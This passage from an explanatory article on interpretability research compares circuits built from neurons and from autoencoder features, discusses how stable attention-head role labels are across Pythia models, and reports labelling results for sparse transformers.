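If the gap is 4 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit and 0 with everything averaged, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.8 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.95. A circuit of about 200 neurons had a faithfulness close to 1 and was roughly as small as the circuits made of autoencoder features. Removing those neurons almost eliminated the gap.

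Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse, partly because they used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Circuits made from the activations inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than those made from its output. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training.

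A small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it has one meaning, since a neuron could belong to many circuits and do something different in each. This may not matter much for finding and changing a behaviour, but it matters more for naming neurons. On another task, Arora and colleagues assign steps, such as getting from a city to its state, to small sets of neurons.

Bayat Makou's study undermines "the circuit" as a unit, but it supports role labels for some of the circuit's heads, which seem to have a stable role. In Pythia-1.4b, 25 heads attend to the right answer, as induction heads should, and all 25 had connections that appeared in all five of the study's conditions. In all five models, previous token heads were also more common among the shared parts than chance would predict.

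Even these labels are incomplete. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe another team's finding that a name mover head can keep its role while its internal signals differ considerably between sentence templates. The label "name mover" would then describe the head's role correctly but would not identify the features it uses.

Designers may also be able to make neurons into better units. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. A language model labelled 100 of these neurons and used each label to predict which texts activate the neuron. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing. That is a large improvement, but given Heap's result, a sparse transformer with random weights would be a useful comparison on the same test.
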